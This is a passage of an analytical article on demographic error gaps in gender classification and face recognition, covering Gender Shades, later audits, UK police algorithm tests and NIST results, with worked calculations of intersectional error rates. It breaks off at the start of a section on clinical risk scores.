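Evaluating these classifiers by gender or skin type alone would also have revealed gaps, whereas the invented X-ray program performed the same for every coarse group. Microsoft's error rate was 8 points higher for women than for men and 12 points higher for darker than for lighter skin. But the gap between darker women and lighter men was nearly 21 points, and much of it was interaction, as defined by the earlier formula. Compared with lighter men, the error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter women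 and 6.0 points higher for darker men. If the two effects had only added together, Microsoft would have misclassified 7.7% of darker women instead of nearly 21%.

| | Predicted for darker women | Observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.7% | 20.8% | 13.1 points |
| Face++ | 5.9% | 34.5% | 28.6 points |
| IBM | 18.8% | 34.7% | 15.9 points |

The additive prediction for Microsoft is about 21 errors among the 271 darker women, but the service made about 56. Only the additive scale works here. On the ratio scale, Microsoft's prediction would require dividing by zero, because it made no errors on lighter men, and IBM's predicted error rate would be 284%. IBM's 0.3% error rate for lighter men, the reference group, reflects one misclassified man.

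Microsoft's single-attribute error rates give a closer estimate of its error rate for darker women, because both already include the errors on those women. Adding the 10.7% for women to the 12.9% for darker skin and subtracting the overall 6.3% gives 17.3%.

### Two problems in the published figures

*Gender Shades* calls these rates one minus the "positive predictive value" (PPV), or precision. For women, PPV would be the share of faces labeled female that belong to women. The paper's PPV figures appear instead to be the share of women whom the service labeled female. That is the true positive rate, and the paper has a separate row labeled with that term.

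The Face++ results on darker faces show that the PPV row, not the true positive row, contains the accuracy for each gender. Accuracy on all darker faces must equal the average of the accuracies on the 271 women and the 318 men, weighted by their numbers. The paper gives this overall accuracy as 83.5%. The weighted average is 83.7% for the PPV row (65.5% for women and 99.3% for men) and 86.8% for the true positive row (98.8% and 76.6%).

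A second check also suggests that the labels for true positive rate and precision appear to be swapped. If Face++ correctly labeled 65.5% of darker women and 99.3% of darker men, it labeled about 180 darker faces female, and about 178 of those were women. That is 98.8%, exactly the figure in the true positive row. Buolamwini and Gebru also interpret the high "true positive rates" for women as meaning that a face labeled female probably does belong to a woman, which describes precision. The apparent swap doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, but anyone who uses the printed labels to calculate how many women the services missed will get the wrong answer.

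The other problem affects only Face++. Its error rates for the four intersectional groups average 9.2%, although its overall rate is 10.0%. The printed rates for all lighter faces and for lighter men imply that the service misclassified about 9.8% of lighter women, so the printed 6.0% is probably a mistake. Using 9.8% raises the additive prediction for darker women from 5.9% to 9.7% and lowers the interaction to about 25 percentage points, still the largest of the three services.

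### Was it the photographs?

Skin type and country were correlated in this test set. Everyone from Senegal and Rwanda had darker skin, and nearly everyone from the Nordic countries had lighter skin. The European portraits also tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. Poor photographs from some of the African parliaments could therefore have produced a gap unrelated to the people in them.

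To test whether differences between countries' photographs explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, which had 437 portraits of consistent quality, 346 of darker people and 91 of lighter people. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of darker women and no one else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of darker women, 0.5% of darker men, and no lighter people. IBM's error rate was 33.1% for darker women and at most 5.7% for any other group. Although the subset had only about 27 lighter women, the pattern matched the full set, and Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that differences in the photographs could not fully explain the gap. They did not attribute it to skin color alone, writing that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

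The study has other limits. The services offered only two gender labels, and the companies did not say whether these meant sex or gender identity, so the test could not measure how the software treats transgender or non-binary people. "Darker" is a coarse group that merges three skin types, although the supplementary material breaks the results down by all six. The portraits were posed and well lit, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected the services to do better on them than on everyday pictures.

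The companies had also fixed the threshold between "male" and "female", so customers could not trade one kind of error for the other. Only IBM's service returned a confidence score with its label. The scores were near 1 for lighter men and women but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women.

Gender classification is a different task from face recognition. Labeling a woman as a man is not the same as mistaking her for another person, so these error rates do not indicate how often a police search would pick out an innocent person.

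### The 2019 re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the companies' names removed, and published it with the names two months later. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same benchmark in August 2018 to see whether naming the companies had changed anything. All three had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos.

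| Errors on darker women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, mostly because they made fewer errors on darker women, the group with the most room for improvement. Darker women still had the highest error rate at every company. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter men, so their error rates for darker women are also the gaps between their best- and worst-served groups.

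Microsoft nearly closed the 2017 gap on the same portraits, so the gap was not an unavoidable result of photographing dark skin. The improvement is weaker evidence that public naming caused it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as fast as the others from a worse starting point. The published paper also gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the benchmark and tune its product to it.

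The choice of confidence threshold can greatly affect a reported error rate. IBM tested its new version on a replica of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. Both figures can be correct, because IBM counted only answers in which the classifier's confidence exceeded 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. But the more hard cases a threshold excludes, the lower the error rate, and IBM's earlier scores suggest that many of those cases would be darker women. An error rate calculated this way should be reported with the share of each group that the classifier left unanswered.

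### The dispute with Amazon

Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition service to police forces, rejected the findings. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud division, called the research misleading and made four main objections.

The first objection was that the audit tested "facial analysis", which labels features such as smiles and gender, and then drew conclusions about "facial recognition", which matches faces. Wood said that the two used different technology and different training data. He was right about this, and the *Gender Shades* figures have the same limit. But the objection doesn't challenge the 31% error rate itself, only what people inferred from it.

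His second objection was that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold. Amazon recommended 99% for police work, but that recommendation was for matching faces, and a customer who asks for a gender label usually wants one for every face.

Wood also said the researchers had used an outdated version, because Amazon had significantly improved the product in November 2018. The test took place that August, so it evaluated the version customers were using at the time.

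Amazon had run its own test of gender classification on 12,000 photographs, a larger sample than the parliamentary portraits, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found "no significant difference in accuracy" across ethnicities. However, Amazon's post gives no error rates, and the comparison may have been a single-attribute evaluation that averaged over men and women, so the post doesn't show how the service performed on Black women.

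AI researchers replied in an open letter that Amazon's posts had "misrepresented the technical details for the work". According to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*, the signatories came from universities and companies including Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Intel and Microsoft, and one was Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division.

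An independent test later gave some support to Amazon's claim of improvement. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. Amazon classified gender correctly in 99.75% of the photographs and Microsoft in 99.94%, and at both companies the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was half a percentage point or less. Clarifai's accuracy was only 86% overall, and it was 19.1 percentage points lower for darker women than for lighter men.

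The celebrity pictures were an easier test than those of the parliamentarians. They came from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection that developers commonly use to train face software, so the services may have been trained on some of them. Microsoft's service could also name the celebrity in 98.7% of the pictures.

The gaps were still wide on other tasks. Microsoft's and Amazon's age estimates, counted as correct if within eight years, were 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for each company's best-served group. Raji and colleagues suggested that companies may fix only the tasks on which auditors have publicly embarrassed them. The results fit that explanation, but there are no earlier figures for age to show whether those gaps had also been shrinking.

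Amazon's age results were 16.8 points worse for darker than for lighter faces, and 12.3 points worse for women than for men. The gap between lighter men and darker women was 29.1 points, the sum of those gaps. The gaps always add up this way when the four groups are the same size, whether or not skin type and gender interact. A reader of a balanced test can therefore calculate the gap between lighter men and darker women from the single-attribute gaps, but not the rates for lighter women or darker men.

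### Is skin tone the cause?

An audit that sorts photographs by skin type can show that a service fails darker-skinned women more often, but not that skin color is the cause. Two research teams, one mainly at IBM and the other at Amazon, tried to separate the effect of skin color from the effects of features that go with it. Both companies' products had done badly in the audits.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, rebuilt an approximate version of the parliamentary benchmark, with 1,204 portraits, and tested IBM's August 2018 service on it. The service correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of darker women and at least 98.5% of every other group. The researchers then lightened and darkened the faces by changing only their brightness, because almost all the variation in skin color in these portraits lay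 in brightness rather than hue. One method shifted the brightness of the whole image by a fixed amount. The other, which looked more realistic, adjusted brightness to match the range of tones in a target skin type.

Changing the women's skin tone in the images rarely changed the service's answers. Lightening the skin of the 212 darker women corrected 5 errors with the simpler method and 9 with the more realistic one. Darkening the skin of the 296 lighter women produced no new errors with the simpler method and 2 with the more realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

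That is a fair summary for all 212 women, but slightly too strong for the gap. The service had misclassified about 37 of them, so the nine who changed category were roughly a quarter of the errors. Skin tone may therefore account for some of the problem, but the service still classified most of the misclassified women as men after lightening.

Most of the misclassified darker women had short hair, so the researchers examined hair length next. IBM's service correctly classified 75% of darker women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter women. Hair length mattered, and short hair was more common among darker women (72%, against 46% of lighter women). But the service still did worse on darker women at either length, by 15 percentage points for short hair and 7.5 for long. If the effects of skin type and hair length simply added up, the error rate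 for darker women with short hair would have been 17.5%, but it was 25%.

The researchers also trained classifiers on pictures cropped to exclude hair. The gap remained, so something in the face itself was causing it. One of these classifiers correctly labeled 66% of darker women and 81% of lighter women, and another, with better features, 82% and 98%. Analysis of a separate classifier that the researchers had built suggested that lips, eyes and cheeks, often with makeup, were enough to produce the label "female". This may help explain the gap, since celebrities wearing makeup dominate the common training sets. But the researchers could not inspect IBM's product, so the analysis does not establish that makeup or facial structure causes the gap there.

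In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues ran something closer to a controlled experiment. They used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. Within each set, the faces varied in skin tone, hair length and apparent gender but were otherwise as similar as possible. Paid annotators recorded how each face looked, and the team treated their answers as the truth. The team discarded unrealistic and ambiguous pictures, and those that looked like children or teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

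The researchers then tested two gender classifiers they had trained themselves, not commercial products. On a replica of the parliamentary benchmark, both did much worse on darker-skinned women, just as the commercial classifiers had. On the artificial faces, they got similar results for lighter and darker faces that were otherwise alike, but made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Their errors also depended on gender, age and facial hair.

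The two teams' findings on hair are compatible. Short hair can make a classifier more likely to misclassify a woman as a man, even if it is not the main reason for the accuracy gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women. Both teams found little or no effect from skin tone alone.

However, the face generator in the second experiment was trained mostly on pictures of white people, and by default it produced mostly white-looking faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human annotations to steer it toward a wider range. If its darker faces still had largely European bone structure, the experiment removed the differences that Muthukumar's team suspected. It would then show whether pigment causes the errors, but not whether the classifiers fail African women.

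Separating unequal error rates from their causes resolves most of the apparent disagreement with *Gender Shades*. A company fixing its product needs to know the cause, because adding more dark-skinned faces to the training data will help little if the errors stem from hairstyles or cheekbones. Muthukumar and colleagues recommended training data that vary in profession, culture and wealth as well as ethnicity. But a woman in Senegal's parliament whom a service classifies as a man is misclassified whatever the reason. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that audits of real photographs measure unequal results in the population they sample, but warn against assuming that the same figures hold elsewhere. The parliamentary portraits in *Gender Shades* showed middle-aged Africans and Scandinavians, who do not represent Americans well.

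### What the companies withdrew

In June 2020, during racial justice protests in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market and shut down its service. Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. These decisions concerned face matching, and only IBM's also ended the sale of gender labels. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire features that inferred gender, age and similar attributes from a face.

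Raji and colleagues had already questioned whether equal accuracy at gender classification was worth pursuing. They argued that a correct gender label can reinforce stereotypes and that the task leaves out anyone who does not fit the two categories. They also described how failures in face analysis had locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. By their argument, closing the accuracy gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men would not have made the product acceptable.

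### Multimodal models

The withdrawals did not end automated gender classification, because anyone can now show a photograph to a general-purpose AI model and ask for the person's gender. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested this with four models that accept text, images, sound and video: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models with public weights, Gemma 3n, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal. All four date from 2025, and none was a leading model by the end of 2026.

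On one set of faces, taken from videos of paid participants, the models identified gender correctly in 95% to 99% of cases, but three of them were less accurate on women.

| Misclassification rate | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3n | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The samples were small, with 120 faces in each group, so Gemini's gap reflects only seven misclassified women and one misclassified man. On a second set of faces, three of the models were right 94% to 98% of the time, but Phi-4 was right only 49% of the time, about chance. Both collections had labels for skin tone as well as gender, but Elobaid's gender results compare women with men without dividing either group by skin tone. Dividing them would have taken one more tabulation, and that comparison revealed the problem in 2017.

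By October 2019, the gap had nearly closed at Microsoft and Amazon, though on an easy test, and it was still wide at Clarifai. Published error rates for women in models now in use are far lower than the roughly 20% that Face++ and IBM had in 2017, but they could still hide a much higher rate for darker women. For example, an error rate of 5.8% for all women could mean 23% for a quarter of them and almost no errors for the rest.

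Other recent work studies how AI systems depict people rather than how they recognize them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examined 3,200 images that Google's and OpenAI's image generators produced from four neutral prompts for a picture of a person. The two systems were skewed in different directions, and skin tone varied with gender in ways that a count by gender or skin tone alone would have missed. These differences concern whom a system shows, so they cannot be read as error rates.

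Elobaid did report intersectional results for another task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Gemini's overall accuracy was 90.0%, and the table breaks this down by race and sex.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80.1% | 91.1% | 85.6% |
| Black | 94.5% | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Indian | 87.9% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| White | 91.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% |
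| All | 88.5% | 91.5% | 90.0% |

Accuracy differed by 3 points between women and men and by at most about 7 points between racial groups, but Asian women scored more than 14 points below both Black women and white men. Black women, who did worst in every gender classification test, tied for the best result here and scored 7 points above Black men. In the other three racial groups, men scored higher than women. Asian women had the lowest accuracy with Gemini and Qwen, while Indian women had the lowest with Gemma (64%) and Phi-4 (55%). An auditor who checked only darker-skinned women because of the findings in *Gender Shades* would have missed Gemini's lower accuracy for Asian women.

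## Government laboratory tests of face recognition

The audits of commercial services mostly tested gender labeling rather than face matching. Government laboratories have tested matching, often with police or immigration photographs that outside auditors cannot obtain.

Matching takes two forms. In one-to-one verification, software compares a face with a single stored image, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. A false match lets an impostor in, and a missed match locks the owner out. In one-to-many search, software compares a photograph with a whole database, as police do to identify a face from a security camera.

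A search gives the software many more chances to be wrong than a single comparison does. Suppose two photographs of different people have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and the comparisons are independent. A search for someone who is not in a database of 180,000 images will then return a false match about 16% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^180,000 ≈ 0.16. If the chance per comparison were ten times higher for some group, that group's rate would be about 83%, which is only five times as high. The gap between groups in single comparisons is therefore not the same as the gap in searches, and a false positive rate measured on one database does not apply to a larger one.

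A false match in a police search harms whoever in the database resembles the person in the photograph. Wilding and Booth describe such a case in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Thames Valley Police ran a search using footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, and the software matched it to Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer who lived 100 miles away in Southampton. Officers arrested him at home and held him for almost ten hours. Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The force told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied that the arrest was unlawful and said its officers had judged the likeness for themselves.

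### The test of the UK police database

Police forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests of the search software. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had bought the software from the German company Cognitec and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test it. The laboratory finished its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), in October 2025, and the Home Office published it that December.

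The laboratory used photographs of 401 people aged 12 to 76, mostly from agencies that supply actors and extras, with some teenage volunteers from the Police Cadets. Each person had a custody-style portrait and several everyday pictures, including selfies. For the database, the Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or White). In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the person, so a correct match was possible. In 3,914 searches, it contained no photograph of the person, so any match was false.

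With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database. But without a threshold, it also returns candidates when the person is not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, it returned a false match in 2.7% of such searches. The table breaks down this false positive identification rate (FPIR) by the sex and ethnicity of the person in the search photograph.

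| FPIR at threshold 0.8 | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The 5.5% for Black people describes neither Black women nor Black men. The test included 60 Black women and 51 Black men, and their rates average back to the published figure:

(60 × 9.9% + 51 × 0.4%) / 111 = 5.5%

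Single-attribute evaluation would have shown the gaps by ethnicity and by sex, but it would have misled readers about which groups were affected. Someone who read only those figures would conclude that Black men face a much higher rate than Asian men, when in this test Black men's rate was less than a tenth of Asian men's. News coverage has often quoted only the coarse figures, as Wilding and Booth did in their article on Choudhury.

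Almost all of Black women's rate comes from the interaction between race and sex. Compared with White men, the rate is 0.1 percentage points higher for White women and 0.4 points higher for Black men. If these differences simply added up, the rate for Black women would be 0.5%, but it is more than 9 points higher than that.

Ratios are much less reliable than differences here. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for White women at certain settings. The arithmetic is correct, but the rate for White women is based on about one false match in roughly 1,600 searches, and one more would have about halved the ratio. The 10-point difference between Black and White women would barely change with one more false match, although 60 women is still a small sample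 for estimating the rate among all Black women.

Among Asian subjects, by contrast, the rate was higher for men than for women, but the laboratory did not find the difference statistically significant. "Asian" is a coarse category that covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and any other Asian background, and the laboratory reports no separate results for these groups. The police codes that volunteers chose would have allowed separate results, but with only 98 Asian subjects, each group would have been tiny, and smaller still once divided by sex. "Black" likewise combines Caribbean, African and other backgrounds.

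The laboratory also compared age groups and found an FPIR of 0.1% for people aged 42 and over and 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. It did not break down error rates by age, sex and ethnicity together, so the results cannot show whether the 9.9% rate for Black women hides a higher rate among young Black women.

### The gap at other thresholds

All these rates belong to one threshold. The laboratory repeated the calculation at four others.

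| FPIR | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there are no false matches, so there is no gap. At 0.7, seven in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database return a false match. As the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the gap between Black women and Black men grows from 9.5 to 45 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates shrinks from about 25 to less than 3. Asian men and Asian women switch order in their false match rates between 0.8 and 0.75. Black women have the highest rate at every threshold that produces any false matches.

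A high threshold causes more missed matches, which mostly affect different groups than false matches do. At 0.9, the software missed 8.1% of the people who were in the database. It missed 17.0% of Black men, although they had one of the lowest false positive rates at 0.8. It missed 9.9% of Black women, 9.5% of White men and 7.9% of White women, but only 3.1% of Asian women and 1.0% of Asian men. The laboratory found statistically significant differences between the three ethnic groups, but the difference between Black men and Black women fell just short of significance. Combining missed and false matches into a single accuracy score would hide which groups each type of error affects.

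The test suggests that a compromise threshold would miss few additional people. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut Black women's FPIR from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of all people correctly found fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. But the test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, and police often search with footage from security cameras or doorbells. The laboratory notes that scores change with image quality, so a threshold that works for the test photographs may be wrong for that footage.

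### Who the search is for

The FPIR is broken down by the demographic group of the person in the search photograph, but the person harmed is the one the search wrongly returns. The two usually, but not always, belong to the same group. The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top false candidate, first with equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups, and then with the mix of searches adjusted to match police arrest figures. The next table shows the results at a threshold of 0.7. The shares of searches in its middle column come from those arrest figures.

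| | Share of false candidates, equal searches | Share of searches, arrest mix | Share of false candidates, arrest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 9% | 16% |
| Asian women | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 7% | 27% |
| White women | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 69% | 29% |

Changing the mix of searches cut Black women's share of the false candidates from 37% to 9% and raised White men's from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that who police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. That is right for the make-up of the candidate list, but the algorithm still has an effect. With the new mix, Black women would account for 1% of the searches but 9% of the false candidates, while White men would account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the false candidates.

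Asian men account for 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false candidates. For some groups, a higher false positive rate compounds the effect of disproportionate arrests. If police arrest a group more often than its share of the population would predict, they will probably search for it more often too, and each search is more likely to return a false match.

Neither column gives the real risk, because the real database is about a hundred times the size of the test database and does not contain equal numbers from each group. If its photographs followed the arrest figures, about 190,000 of the 19 million would show Black women, compared with 30,000 in the test. A Black woman's photograph could then be confused with six times as many Black women's faces, so at the same threshold her FPIR would probably be higher than the laboratory measured. The number of photographs of White men would increase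 far more, to about 13 million, so the gap between the two groups might be smaller.

### The replacement algorithm

By the time these results came out, the Home Office had bought a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same people and almost the same database in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The Idemia algorithm scores matches on a different scale. Its lowest score for a true match was 3981 and its highest for a false match was 3051, so any threshold in between gave no errors of either kind for any group.

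An algorithm that made no errors on this test set may still make errors in use. The laboratory could locate the gap between the scores of true and false matches because it already had all the scores. In a much larger database, the best false match for a given photograph will tend to score higher, and a blurred photograph will lower the scores of true matches. Either change narrows the gap. The laboratory's results outside the safe range give some idea of what might then happen, and they are easiest to interpret alongside the old algorithm's results at a setting with a similar overall rate.

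| FPIR | Cognitec, threshold 0.8 | Idemia, threshold 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The new algorithm spreads its false matches much more evenly. Black women still have the highest rate, but it is about twice the average instead of nearly four times. At a looser threshold, with an overall FPIR of 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.6% for Black men, but the laboratory found no statistically significant differences among the six groups. It counts a system as equitable if the differences are not significant, so a system with a real gap can be rated equitable when the sample is small.

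At a very strict threshold, the new algorithm missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, whereas the old algorithm missed more Black men than Black women. Where Idemia's software makes errors, Black women therefore have the highest rates of both false matches and missed matches.

Both tests used photographs of the same 60 Black women, so the second does not independently confirm that Black women are the hardest group for these systems. The laboratory first used the photographs to test NEC's NeoFace, the Metropolitan Police's software, and used them again in 2026 to test a live face recognition system, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. If a few of the volunteers happen to resemble people in the custody images, the resemblance may affect the results of every algorithm tested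 on them.

### What the police did with the threshold

The Home Office wrote in its summary that the old algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not name the threshold that police use, but wrote that at this threshold the algorithm finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where Black women's false positive identification rate was 9.9% or more. The gap between groups was therefore probably not confined to unusual settings.

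Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. According to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents, the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

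The documents, as reported, do not establish the reason for that drop. In the laboratory, even the strictest setting lost only about 8% of true matches. Either most of the leads that disappeared were false, or real police photographs score so much lower than the laboratory's that the higher threshold also removed many true matches. Forces had a reason to object only in the second case. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the tool is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

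The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the problem only a week or so before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Cognitec's marketing manager told the trade publication Biometric Update that the police were running version 5.5 of the company's software when version 5.9 was available, and that upgrades since version 5.5 had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The laboratory did not test version 5.9.

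The Home Office pointed to its safeguards, which require a trained operator and then an investigating officer to check every match by eye and treat it as intelligence rather than evidence. The laboratory's figures exclude these checks, so 9.9% is the rate at which the software returns a wrong person, not the rate at which police act on one. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how much the checks help.

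In November 2026, the inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that some acted on matches without enough further inquiry, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays Guardian coverage. They found that officers relied too heavily on the software in a small number of cases, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings weaken the argument that human review makes the software's errors harmless, though the coverage gives no count of wrongful arrests.

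The replacement has been slow to arrive. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to try it out early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, said that forces could start using it "from next year" and described it as proven to be "highly accurate and without bias". The laboratory had found only that it made no errors within a range of thresholds on one set of photographs. The Home Office had been more careful in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, where it promised to choose settings based on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor fairness in use.

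The same announcement set out plans for a law requiring independent testing for bias by "age, gender or race", and for a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. The wording lists the attributes separately, and a test that followed it literally would have reported the old algorithm's 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, but not the 9.9% for Black women.

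### NIST's tests in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of face recognition algorithms that is open to any developer. Its 2019 report on demographic effects covered nearly 200 algorithms and used millions of photographs from US police, visa, immigration and border records. For one-to-one matching, NIST compared people by sex and country of birth, a finer division than race. False positive rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe, with differences of up to a hundredfold between countries. They were also higher for women than for men. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates on East Asian faces, so the pattern does not come from the faces alone. In searches of US mugshots, Black women had especially high false positive rates, as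 they did in the later British test.

Readers of the report drew different conclusions. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics* emphasized significant differences in the accuracy of some algorithms on women and people with darker skin, along with improvement over earlier research. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that news coverage misled the public because the most accurate algorithms showed "vanishingly small" differences between groups. The Security Industry Association, an industry body, made the same case in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* and added that key US government programs use the most accurate systems.

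The two readings are compatible. An average over 200 algorithms doesn't describe any product in use, and a weak entry from a small laboratory isn't evidence against the best algorithms. But the best algorithms protect only people whose government has bought one. British police were using an old version of a commercial product that had a large gap. The government laboratory's results for Idemia support the think tank's point about what is possible, and its results for Cognitec show why a buyer has to test the version and threshold it will use.

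High accuracy at finding people can also hide frequent false matches. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that the best algorithms match a face with more than 99% accuracy so long as software can detect both eyes. That figure measures how often the software finds the right person when they are in the database. Cognitec's software also exceeded 99% by that measure, but at the same settings it returned a false match for one in ten Black women who were not in the database.

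American police have wrongly arrested people, most of them not white, after false face recognition matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One exception was a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail. A list of known cases cannot give error rates, because it depends on which mistakes come to light and whom police search for.

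In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the leading algorithms in the newest NIST results had changed places on several benchmarks, while differences between demographic groups persisted. These results are for one-to-one matching, so they are more relevant to passport gates and phone locks than to police searches.

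## Clinical risk scores within a single racial or ethnic category

The British police-software tests included too few Asian volunteers to give separate results for each ethnic group. Hospitals keep records on hundreds of thousands of people, and some ask patients for more than a broad racial category. Researchers can use these records to split "Asian" or "White" into smaller groups and check whether a clinical risk score works equally well in each.

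### Twenty-six groups at one Boston hospital

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023), Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues studied 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients could describe themselves with a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers sorted the answers into four coarse groups and 26 granular ones. Patients who gave only a broad category formed their own granular groups, which the paper marks with an asterisk, as in "Asian*". The table accounts for about 390,000 of the visits.

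| Coarse group | Visits | Broad category only | Named granular groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 244,093 | 224,969 (92%) | Other European 8,916; Russian 6,018; Brazilian 1,466; Portuguese 1,427; Eastern European 1,297 |
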